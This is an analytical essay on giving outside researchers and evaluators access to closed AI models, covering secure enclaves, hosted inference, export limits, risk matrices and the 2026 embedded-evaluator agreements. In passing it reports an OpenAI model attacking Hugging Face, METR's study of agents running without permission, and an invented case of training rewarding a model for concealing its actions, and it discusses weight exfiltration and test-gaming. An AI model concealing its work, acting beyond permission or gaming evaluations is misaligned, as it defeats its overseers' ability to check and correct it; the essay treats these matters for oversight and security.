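A company that wants to admit someone must still obey other laws, of which trade-secret law is the most flexible. It generally protects information only while the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret, and an owner can normally share information under a confidentiality agreement and still meet that condition. Trade-secret law is therefore a reason to require an agreement before a researcher sees unpublished weights, but not a good reason to refuse her access.

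Privacy law restricts access to training data and users' conversations, and can restrict access to model weights too. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates Europe's privacy regulators, concluded in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous. If people's details can be extracted from a model, sharing a copy may count as sharing those details. NIH takes a similar view of models trained on its genomic data. The risk is smaller when researchers can only send queries and the company filters the replies, though the filters may also hide what the researchers are looking for.

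Export rules are harder to work around, because they can depend on the researcher's nationality. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes how the US Commerce Department used export controls in June 2026 to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. A commenter on *Model access for third-parties* noted that outside researchers who once got unreleased models directly from a company might now also need the government's approval.

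US law can also treat showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the country as an export to that person's home country. These rules generally don't cover openly published weights. But if the government controls a set of closed weights, the American members of a US university team could start work on them at once, while a foreign colleague would have to wait for a licence.

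## Should researchers receive files or work inside a controlled environment?

A company can send an approved researcher the files or let her work on them inside a controlled environment. Genetic repositories have been moving from downloads to secure platforms. An AI company has even more reason to use secure platforms, because a copy of its weights is a working product that nobody can recall. But whoever runs the environment can usually watch the researcher, and a company under study may learn exactly how she is testing it.

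### Five ways to deliver access

A company can use more than one of these methods for the same model.

| Method | What the researcher submits | What runs where | What comes back | Who sees the logs | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the weights | A request and a signed agreement | Everything runs on her machines | The files themselves | She and her institution | Someone passes on the copy |
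| Research API | Prompts and a list of the internals she wants | The model runs on the company's servers and her analysis on her own | Text, logits, selected activations | The company | Distillation; the company reads her tests or changes the model |
| Code sent to a hosted model | A program that reads or alters the model's computations | Model and program both run on the host's servers | The program's results | The host | The program smuggles out weights; the host reads her method |
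| Hardware-isolated enclave | Encrypted tests, and code that both sides approve | Model and tests both run inside protected chips | Only the results both sides agreed to release | Both sides see what ran, but not each other's secrets | A flaw in the chip, or in code that nobody inspected |
| Company devices on site | Work she does on a company computer | Everything runs on the company's systems | Findings that her agreement lets her take out | The company | The company watches or restricts her; she carries know-how away |

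A copy gives the researcher the most freedom, because she can use any software and the company never learns what she tested. But a copy can leak, as LLaMA did, and few outsiders get copies of the most advanced closed models. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) says that evaluators who get them tend to have deep relationships with the company, and that some work as its employees.

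Developers can offer similar depth without releasing files by having researchers work on site. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) called on-site work the preferred format but "currently unfeasible". By November 2026, OpenAI had begun piloting it.

A research API also keeps the weights with the company, but its designers must decide in advance what it will return. Bucknall and Trager show that the list could be long. Besides logits and activations, researchers may want gradients, attention patterns (which show how much each token draws on the others), or the ability to insert their own functions into the model's computations. New methods will need features that the designers didn't think of, and researchers who can send code don't have to wait for the designers to add them.

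### Sending code to a hosted model

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a US research computing project, already works this way with open models. Researchers use it through a free programming library called NNsight. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes the library as an extension of PyTorch, a standard toolkit for building neural networks.

Suppose a researcher wants to know which layer of a model stores the fact that Paris is in France. She writes a program that runs a prompt about Paris, swaps in one layer's activations from a prompt about Rome, and records whether the answer changes to Italy. NNsight turns her program into an "intervention graph", a list of operations and how they depend on one another, and sends it to NDIF instead of running it on her computer. According to the *NNsight and NDIF* project page, NDIF has already loaded the model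 across many graphics chips. Each chip runs its part of the graph, and NDIF gathers the results and returns them to her.

Many researchers share each loaded model, which greatly reduces the cost. The largest model listed on NDIF's home page, Llama 3.1 405B, has 405 billion weights and is far too big for an ordinary university computer. Researchers can also ask the service to load other models, including checkpoints.

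NDIF has little to protect, because anyone can download the models it hosts. A company that offered a closed model this way would have to make sure that no submitted program returned the weights. The simplest precaution is to limit how much data can leave.

### What an export limit stops

The figures in this example are illustrative. Suppose a closed model has one trillion weights, which take up one byte each, and the host lets each project export 1 GB a day:

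size of the model = 1,000,000,000,000 × 1 byte = 1 TB

time to export it = 1 TB ÷ 1 GB a day = 1,000 days

A thief would need almost three years, by which time the model would probably be obsolete. But the limit also affects honest researchers. Suppose one wants the activations from 100 layers, each with 16,384 values of two bytes:

activations for one token = 100 × 16,384 × 2 bytes ≈ 3.3 MB

activations for a million tokens ≈ 3.3 TB

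The activations for a million tokens, about as much text as eight novels, take up more than three times as much space as the model. With an export allowance of 1 GB a day, transferring them would take about nine years. Exporting everything is therefore impractical as well as risky, and researchers must run their analysis where the model is held. If a researcher sends in a probe that gives each token a two-byte score, the results for all million tokens come to 2 MB, or 0.2% of one day's allowance.

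A volume limit does much less to stop distillation, because text is compact. At about four bytes a token, 1 GB holds roughly 250 million tokens. Anthropic accused Chinese developers of distilling Claude through 16 million exchanges on about 24,000 accounts. If each reply took up 4 KB, the replies totaled 64 GB, or less than 3 MB per account, so a limit strict enough to stop such distillation would also stop most research.

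Instructions for making a weapon or a prompt that defeats the model's safeguards might fit in a few kilobytes. A thief could also divide the weights among ten accounts and finish copying them in 100 days. And a file labelled "scores" may contain something else, just as UK Biobank's users exported participants' records as if they were results. A host therefore needs to check what is being exported and who is requesting it, as well as how much they take.

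### Evaluators have secrets too

The obvious way to make these checks is to record everything a researcher does, but an evaluator's prompts may be the very questions she needs to keep secret. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, call this the problem of mutual privacy. Let *P* be the set of things that one side wants to keep private and *R* the set of things that it requires from the other. The problem is mutual when both of these hold:

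*P*(company) ∩ *R*(evaluator) ≠ ∅

*P*(evaluator) ∩ *R*(company) ≠ ∅

The evaluator and the company each need at least one thing that the other wants to hide. For example, the evaluator may need activations, while the company wants proof that she is staying within the agreed limits.

Bucknall and colleagues give several reasons for hiding a test. The questions might end up in training data, and some, such as those about cyberattacks, may be dangerous. A company that knows how an evaluator calculates the score can also improve the score without making the model any safer. Volkswagen did something similar with software that recognised an official emissions test from details such as the car's speed and steering wheel position. An AI company usually knows when an evaluator is at work, so it wouldn't need software to recognise the test.

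Leaks can also happen by accident. Xu and others, cited by Trask and colleagues, found strong evidence that test data had leaked into the training of about half of 31 models. Some companies promise not to keep certain customers' prompts, but Bucknall and colleagues doubt that an outsider could verify this. The creators of ARC-AGI, a test of reasoning, tested OpenAI's o3 on only a "semi-private" set of questions and kept their fully private set away from the company's servers.

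Secrecy can make an evaluation worse. After METR (then part of ARC) tested an early Anthropic model, Anthropic said it could have helped the evaluators find more worrying behaviour if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues would rather give evaluators more information about the model, even if the evaluators then spend time rediscovering what the company already knows. This trade-off is good when the questions are fixed. In open-ended work, evaluators will often gain more from talking to the engineers than from hiding their methods, and they can have those conversations after running the secret part of the test.

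A neutral intermediary could protect both sides by seeing everything and telling each side only what it needs to know. The company would have to give up some control, and both sides would have to trust the intermediary. Cryptography might help too. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) lists zero-knowledge proofs among the tools in one system for studying private models. These proofs show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. But Bucknall and colleagues note that existing proposals to use such proofs in audits let the company see the whole audit, and they knew of no work on proving that an API keeps no logs.

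### Locking both sides' secrets in one chip

A secure enclave is a protected area of a computer that encrypts its memory, so that even the computer's owner can't read its contents. It can hold a company's model weights and an evaluator's questions at the same time. Trask and colleagues explain how each side can be sure of what the enclave will do with the weights and questions.

The manufacturer builds a secret number into each chip, and the chip uses that number to sign a report on the software it is running. The report contains hashes, short codes that change if anyone alters the software. The company and the evaluator each compare the hashes with those of the software they agreed to run. If the hashes match, the company sends in the encrypted weights and the evaluator sends in the encrypted questions. The enclave runs the test, releases the agreed results and shuts down.

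This works best if both sides can read all the software, but a company may want to hide the code that runs its model. Trask and colleagues point out that even secret code consists of ordinary operations, such as adding two lists of numbers. The enclave can therefore hide code from the evaluator while guaranteeing that the code uses only approved operations, none of which can send data out.

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a 2024 rehearsal by the non-profit OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (then called the AI Safety Institute). GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's test. A researcher wrote the evaluation code using mock versions of the model and dataset, and Anthropic and the institute approved it. The process took 28 minutes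 with everyone on a call. Transferring the data, running the test and returning the results took 71 seconds, and people spent the rest of the time creating and approving the computation.

The first use with real secrets was a 2026 evaluation of Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, tested the model with questions that no model had ever processed, covering weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other hazards. Singapore's AI safety institute then tested it with its own questions about harmful content. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators could not see the weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the questions or the model's responses.

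Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) write in Google's announcement, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts." The technical paper is more careful. Google's engineers did not have time to replace all their proprietary code, so AVERI could not inspect everything that ran, a limit it knew about and accepted. Outsiders also could not rebuild the operating system to confirm that it matched its published source code, and Google's own services signed and verified the report on the software.

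These limits matter because an enclave protects its users only if the cloud provider and the chip's manufacturer don't collude against them. In the 2026 pilot, Google was both the cloud provider and the company under test, so AVERI still had to trust it to some extent. AVERI's questions were nevertheless much safer than in an ordinary API, where the company receives them as plain text. The 2024 rehearsal used Microsoft's cloud, which belonged to neither side. A neutral cloud would also be better for real secrets, if the company is willing to put its encrypted weights there.

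Enclaves also have to get bigger to run larger models. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite ran on a single graphics chip with 80 GB of memory, but the trillion-weight model in the example would need at least 13 such chips just to hold its weights. The 2024 team warned that the timing of messages between chips could reveal proprietary information. Speed is less of a concern because the encryption slows the computation by less than 5%.

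Both pilots asked a model a prepared set of questions. Enclaves are a promising way to run a secret test of this kind, but neither pilot shows that they suit a researcher who wants to look at some activations and then decide what to try next. Each new piece of code would need another round of approval, and Trask and colleagues already consider code review and legal agreements the main bottleneck. A standard agreement and a set of pre-approved programs would probably save more time than faster chips. NIST, the US standards agency, is also working with OpenMined, partly to inform voluntary standards.

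### RUSI's matrix of risks

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report for the British defence think tank RUSI, compares the security risks of different kinds of access. It draws on three workshops and consultations, with 39 experts in all. H (high) means the access is a primary way to carry out the attack, M (medium) means it makes the attack noticeably easier, and L (low) means it contributes only indirectly. A dash means the risk doesn't apply.

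| Access | Model theft | Rebuilding the model from know-how | Tampering | Bypassing safeguards | Use as a weapon | Accidental exposure | Stolen logins | Access that outlasts approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries and answers | M | L | – | H | M | L | M | M |
| Reading internals | H | M | – | M | M | H | M | – |
| Changing internals | M | – | H | H | H | M | M | H |
| Configuration, such as system prompts | – | – | L | M | – | M | M | M |
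| Training data | – | H | M | L | M | H | M | – |
| Evaluation data and results | – | M | L | M | L | H | M | – |
| Tools and outside connections | – | – | – | M | – | – | – | H |
| Computing infrastructure | M | L | M | L | M | M | H | H |

Hurel and colleagues conclude that changing a model's internals is the riskiest kind of access, while queries and evaluation data carry the least risk. Every kind of access carries some risk, and stolen logins are a danger in almost all of them. A company that focuses only on protecting its weights could therefore fail to close an evaluator's old account.

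The ratings measure how much each kind of access helps an attacker, not how much harm the attack would do. Bypassing safeguards through queries gets the same H as stealing a model by reading its internals, though a company can repair a filter but can't recover stolen weights. The matrix also puts weights and activations in the same row. A service like NDIF can return one layer's activations without releasing any weights, so the H for theft would overstate its risk. Google paid for the project. The ratings are mostly expert judgements, which Hurel and colleagues call indicative and want to revise as evidence from real evaluations comes in.

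The report also recommends controls for every risk in the table except tampering. It suggests enclaves, environments that allow no exports, and reviewed logs of each session to guard against theft. It recommends logins that expire automatically so that access doesn't outlast its approval. These controls are sensible, but a company that reviews the session logs could see an evaluator's secret questions. The company could instead record how much data the evaluator receives and when, and let an intermediary that both sides trust review the contents.

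### How METR keeps companies' secrets

An evaluator that wants deep access also has to show that it can protect confidential information. METR sorts its information into six confidentiality levels, from public to "internally siloed". The most restricted information includes which unreleased models it is testing, what they can do and when the tests will take place. Staff refer to each model by an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and to its developer as "playful-panda lab". Only researchers working on that evaluation can query the model or read its transcripts, and they use a separate, secret copy of METR's code. METR shares its methods and tasks more widely within the organisation and eventually publishes much of that work.

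Many of METR's precautions are about conversation. New staff practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews. In its policy, METR warns staff against naming a company in a calendar entry, because a meeting-room display might show it, and against betting on prediction markets about subjects where they may have inside knowledge. METR also records slips and near misses, which is a good way to find weaknesses before a serious leak.

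METR staff are supposed to avoid confirming that they lack access to something, because others could use such denials to work out what they do have. This may help explain why METR might not say whether it had special access to Anthropic's Fable. This reason is good before a release but much weaker once METR has published its findings.

Restricting transcripts to one team limits the damage if an employee is careless or dishonest, but it also leaves fewer colleagues who can spot a mistake in the analysis.

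### What researchers give up

A researcher with a copy of a model can repeat her experiment years later, while one who works in a controlled environment needs the host to keep the same version running. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving each version an arbitrary identifier, so that two teams could check whether they had tested the same model without learning anything else about it. This would help only if the company couldn't quietly give a changed model the old identifier. An enclave could prevent that by calculating a hash of the weights and including it in the signed report.

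The host also controls which tools a researcher can use. If the company supplies the program that reads activations, a mistake in it could affect every outside study, much as the users missing from Facebook's data did. An enclave's list of approved operations could exclude a new technique because nobody has reviewed it. Companies should let researchers bring their own code wherever possible and limit what leaves the system rather than what runs inside it. Researchers can first run the same code on an open model for basic checks, since anyone can inspect every step there.

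Researchers without an institution may find either option hardest. METR requires approved devices, monitors its systems for suspicious activity, and tests or audits its security at least once a year. A lone researcher can't match that, and she may have no lawyer to negotiate an agreement and no money for an enclave. Sending her the weights wouldn't necessarily help, because she would need expensive chips to run them.

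A hosted service would suit her much better. NDIF gives researchers free remote access to its models, and the host handles most of the security. A company could offer an older closed model on similar terms and check what data leaves its system. Its staff might see her code, but that matters much less for a study of how models store facts than for a secret test.

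## What could outside evaluators see and publish inside AI companies in 2026?

Evaluators saw far more inside AI companies in 2026 than in earlier years, but the companies kept considerable control over what evaluators could publish. Evaluators also won a useful new right to tell readers when a company had made them leave something out.

### Permission to publish

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its contracts with evaluators before 2026. Evaluators needed OpenAI's written approval before publishing. OpenAI said it was checking for confidential information and factual errors, which is reasonable, but the contract defined confidential information very broadly. The definition covered the outputs of any model that OpenAI had not released by the proposed publication date, as well as the terms of the contract, so an evaluator would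 have needed permission to disclose the approval requirement. In one excerpt, the confidentiality requirement expired after two years, except for trade secrets, but by then the model would probably have had several successors.

Evaluators still produced useful reports on these terms, including METR's on GPT-5 and Apollo's on o1. OpenAI gave some of them raw chains of thought, or versions of a model that would answer any request. It offered to pay all of them regardless of what they found, and some declined the payment. But readers could not tell whether OpenAI had asked for changes. A company with a veto may rarely need to use it, because evaluators who know about it may leave out what the company would block.

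Anthropic tried a different arrangement, in which METR reviewed reports that Anthropic had written about its own risks. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared drafts with and without redactions, so METR could see what the public version left out. In May 2026, METR (2026) published a more critical review of Anthropic's February report on the risks from automated research. METR did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion, and considered a survey of how staff used the models weak evidence, partly because of its sample size and question framing.

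An evaluator could therefore criticise Anthropic in public and still get invited back. But Anthropic's February report relied heavily on evidence that the public could not see, and METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to withhold it.

### Four companies and a quiet way out

METR's next project, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, assessed the risk that AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI would start running without anyone's knowledge or permission. It covered whole companies rather than particular models, so METR didn't have to wait for a product release. Each company let METR use its most capable internal model and see its raw chain of thought. The companies also shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI and how fast their models were improving.

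METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which non-public facts METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report, and none of the four companies had the right to approve it. METR sent them a draft as a courtesy a week before publication and made minor edits in response to their comments. METR called this a meaningful improvement on earlier agreements that had required a company's approval.

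Any company could also withdraw for any reason until it approved the disclosure of its information, and METR would not tell the public. The report covers four companies, but readers can't tell whether a fifth started and then withdrew. METR mentioned redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions, and it says that companies removed some interesting supporting details without any note in the text.

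METR admits that its need for good relationships with the companies affected its decisions. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. Leaving out weak claims is good practice, but the lack of comparisons is a bigger loss because a customer or regulator might reasonably want to know which company was the most careful. One reader commented under METR's summary that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. This seems right as long as participation is voluntary.

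METR also began to work on company premises. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) dates the first embedded assessment of an AI company's internal systems to March 2026, when one METR employee spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its agents. In July and August, staff from METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models came to attack Hugging Face. They could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They had so much material that they gave a substantial part of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

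### The September pledges

AI companies made much bigger promises after the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September that the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. Sam Altman promised on 12 September that independent evaluators at OpenAI would have employee-like access. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support, according to Charnock and colleagues.

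"Employee-like" access is a vague standard because a company's engineers, lawyers and receptionists have different access. Charnock and colleagues take it to mean the access of an employee who does similar risk assessments, or of a senior alignment researcher. They want the company to give evaluators any further information they request, or else a specific reason for refusing.

On 18 September more than 100 people, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, signed *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a letter from the AI Evaluator Forum, an alliance of evaluation organisations. As a minimum, the signatories asked for outside evaluators inside AI companies to have the same access as highly privileged employees, with exceptions for customers' data. Evaluators would have the same tools and offices as the company's own risk assessors, and could speak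 candidly with staff one-on-one.

Most of the other conditions concern independence. An AI company should not own or govern its evaluator, have other significant business with it, or make any payment depend on the findings. The signatories also wanted each company to admit several evaluators and let them publish their disagreements. They asked for protection against retaliatory lawsuits and for funding that would continue after an unflattering report.

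Under the letter's proposal, companies could redact what evaluators publish only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety, and the redaction process would have a time limit. The intellectual property exception is broad, because a company can plausibly claim it for almost anything about how it trains a model.

OpenAI published its own principles four days later. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that the company wanted assessors to examine its safety claims, meaning specific, testable assertions about a model. Companies would get time to fix problems before an assessor published them, and could ask for redactions. That delay makes sense if the assessor has found a way past a safety filter, but less sense if the finding is that a public statement was misleading, since nobody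 could exploit that.

Apollo Research was enthusiastic about the pledges but wanted them carried out in full. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development, and that meaningful testing requires employee-level access. A day later, its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that the programmes might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little effect on a company's decisions.

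Anthropic was the first of the two companies to announce a programme after the pledges. In *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026, it said it had started to give a METR team employee-like access, was working with SecureBio and Accenture, and had begun talks with Hugging Face. Anthropic said evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. It said it would not simply publish the evidence because some of it could help malicious people and some, such as details of computing power and training, was commercially sensitive. Instead, evaluators would look at the evidence and report conclusions they could justify.

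### What the agreements allow

OpenAI announced its four agreements on 16 November. Apollo will test four claims, including that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers and that the company could detect any reasoning behind such behaviour. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and can set its own priorities within that run. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a review of OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception and manipulation. Goodfire, which specialises in interpreting models' internals, will help monitor and debug training.

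The table compares these agreements with METR's work at Anthropic, using figures on staffing, interviews and payment from Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). A dash means the table lists no specific term, though one may exist.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Goodfire at OpenAI | METR at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
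| Duration | 12 August to 29 October 2026 | Four months | – | – | Six weeks from early December |
| Staff | Equal to about 2.5 full-time people | Six | – | – | – |
| Models and records | Internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results, records of interventions in training | Model internals, analysed on Goodfire's own platform | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from one training run | A handful of models, raw chains of thought, selected tests, many transcripts, safety documents |
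| Contact with employees | About 15 interviews | Pre-approved employees; others only after telling OpenAI | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers | – | – |
| Payment | None, apart from free tokens | – | – | METR accepts no funding from AI companies | None; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace |
| Company approval of staff | – | – | – | – | Required for each person |
| Redaction rights | Any non-public information | Confidential information, but not a finding simply because it is unfavourable | – | – | Intellectual property and other non-public information; no results on internal-only models |
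| Publication delay | – | OpenAI's disclosure period | OpenAI's disclosure period | OpenAI's disclosure period | OpenAI's disclosure period; it reads the report in advance |
| Appeal | – | OpenAI's dispute procedure | OpenAI's dispute procedure | OpenAI's dispute procedure | OpenAI contact, then executives and a board committee |

OpenAI's agreements are narrow, but they cover well-chosen material. Apollo and METR will both get checkpoints, and the o3 study showed that comparing checkpoints can reveal things that examining only the finished model cannot. Apollo will also see records of how OpenAI intervened in training, which Apollo had asked for in its proposal for training-run assessments.

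Goodfire's work, by contrast, is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Such work could easily make models safer, but it is not much of an independent check, so it would be a mistake to include Goodfire when counting the outsiders who have independently examined OpenAI.

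OpenAI's control over Transluce's staffing is easier to defend. OpenAI can screen people for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, and few companies would let strangers use their internal systems without such screening. But a company could reject a persistent critic on one of these grounds. Naming the people rejected would be unfair to them, but an evaluator could safely publish how many were rejected.

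None of these arrangements has the open-ended form that Charnock and colleagues propose. They want continuous assessments, with a detailed public report at least every three months, because a company's models and practices can change a great deal within weeks of a fixed-term review. They also want the company to publish which recommendations it will adopt and report on its progress.

### What each rule does to a finding

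To illustrate the publication rules with an invented example, suppose Apollo examines OpenAI's training records and finds that 30 of 1,000 tasks rewarded a model for hiding what it had done.

OpenAI could ask Apollo to redact the number and the description of the tasks as confidential. Apollo could still report that training had sometimes rewarded concealment, but readers could not judge whether this was a minor mistake or a serious failure. Mowshowitz quotes Apollo's assurance that OpenAI cannot ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. This limit is valuable but hard to enforce, because the evidence for an unfavourable finding will nearly always contain something confidential. A company that wanted to hide the finding could usually give confidentiality as its reason.

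If an engineer then tells Apollo that her team noticed the tasks months ago and left them in, Apollo cannot publish this unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently, for instance by finding a dated document. The rule is reasonable because one employee can be wrong or can be talking about a different project, but it also lets OpenAI decide whether to confirm an embarrassing remark about itself. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Readers would know that Apollo had heard something relevant, but not whether OpenAI had refused because the remark was false, confidential, or true but embarrassing.

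The most restrictive rule applies to Transluce, which will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce cannot publish any results about such models, which outsiders have the fewest other ways to study. If it found that an internal model tended to conceal mistakes and a released one did not, its public report would cover only the released one. OpenAI has an obvious commercial reason for this, as rivals might learn from the results what its next product can do. But Apollo Research points out that some of the most severe risks may arise from a company's internal use of a model, often long before release.

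OpenAI's 2025 contract tied the restriction to whether a model was public on the proposed publication date, so releasing the model could lift it. Transluce's announcement gives no end date for its ban. The complete findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can also take complaints directly to the committee. Because the committee can act on a dangerous result even if the public never hears of it, the ban harms safety less than it harms public knowledge.

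Evaluators have tried to make up for these restrictions with what Apollo Research calls "meta-transparency", the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of their work. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes OpenAI's agreement to meta-transparency as essential to the pilot. Transluce will report what access it asked for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. It can also say whether the redactions meaningfully affected those conclusions.

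In the example, meta-transparency would let readers tell whether Apollo found 30 tasks it cannot describe or never saw the training records. The two cases call for very different levels of confidence, and under OpenAI's older contract readers might not have known which one applied. Meta-transparency cannot replace the evidence, however, because readers still have to trust the evaluator's judgement about which omissions matter.

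### METR's report on Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic is the best test so far of how these rules operate, because METR has already published the results. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) examines how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR had the right to say whether Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material.

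METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate. One of the main measurements used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score:

acceleration = growth in score since October 2025 ÷ growth from March 2024 to October 2025

According to Bot Mutiny, METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. A factor of 2 would mean that Anthropic made as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at the old pace.

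The confidence interval doesn't capture all the uncertainty. METR got results from 1.1 to 2.9 when it varied its analysis, and 1.4 when it included models from all developers. The 1.4 result could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models, or that the company tunes its models to benchmarks less than others do. METR said it would not be surprised if the true overall figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and called that estimate substantially uncertain too. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. Much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers, so it is less certain that messier work accelerated as much.

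Readers can examine these estimates but not most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it. According to METR, Anthropic said it wanted to keep confidential details from helping rival developers move faster. METR published a table of important evidence that it could and could not discuss, but found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted removed.

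The missing evidence matters more because it was ambiguous. METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to interpret it. Readers can reasonably rely on one competent team to interpret clear evidence, but ambiguous evidence needs more people to look at it. Here the public has to rely on a small team that had 11 weeks.

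Anthropic's explanation is plausible. Details of how a company doubled its rate of progress would be among the most useful things a rival could read, and Amodei had just called for the industry to slow down. But the redactions also protected Anthropic's lead, and outsiders cannot tell how many of them served only that purpose. A time limit on the redactions would help, because a technique that gives a rival an advantage in November may be common knowledge a year later, and Anthropic could then release the evidence with little harm.

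### A threshold of two

The factor of 2 matters because Anthropic had chosen it as an early warning. The company's policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", which Anthropic crosses when overall capabilities improve, or are expected to improve, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, if automation of research is a plausible cause (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*).

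In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of 2. METR also had the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate was just below 2, and that Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic added in the private version that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from the private version's figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

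The public sentence was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate, but it left readers far too confident that the company was below its own threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July were low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

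Outsiders could not have discovered this difference by querying Claude. That is a strong reason to let evaluators read private reports, even when the company can redact what the evaluators write. Anthropic also deserves some credit for letting METR publish the comparison.

Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted report. She concluded from the public version that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold, while Anthropic had just told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The public figures cannot resolve the disagreement, because 2 is well inside both METR's confidence interval and its wider range. The redacted evidence might resolve it or might only show how difficult the judgement is.

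### Who may talk to an evaluator?

Critics of OpenAI's programme have objected most to the limits on assessors' conversations with employees. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to have real permission to talk to employees. Apollo can speak freely to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else contacts its team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. Von Arx also said no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

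These limits reinforce the attestation rule. If an engineer tells Apollo something important and OpenAI won't confirm it, Apollo would naturally look for independent proof in old messages between colleagues. Without them, it depends on someone having recorded the matter in a document it can see. It is also hard for an employee to raise a concern in confidence if the assessor must first tell the company about the approach. OpenAI could make this easier by telling employees in writing what they may share with each assessor and promising not to punish anyone who follows those instructions in good faith.

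OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not yet on the approved list and can use a formal process to get statements about things they learn informally. It said no standards exist for embedded evaluations and it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to the tools and models most important for assessing its key safety claims. The reply is reasonable for a first attempt, but it doesn't address the complaint that Altman had promised something else. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's, and Mowshowitz reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable. He still welcomes the pilots because nobody forced OpenAI to run them.

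### AEF-1 and its gaps

When readers have to take so much on trust, they need to know what connects the evaluator to the company. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, is meant to make evaluators disclose this consistently. It ends with a checklist that an evaluator fills in for each project. The conditions include that the company had no organisational or financial control over the evaluator, and that the evaluator clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest. METR used the standard for its report on four companies, and Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its work at OpenAI.

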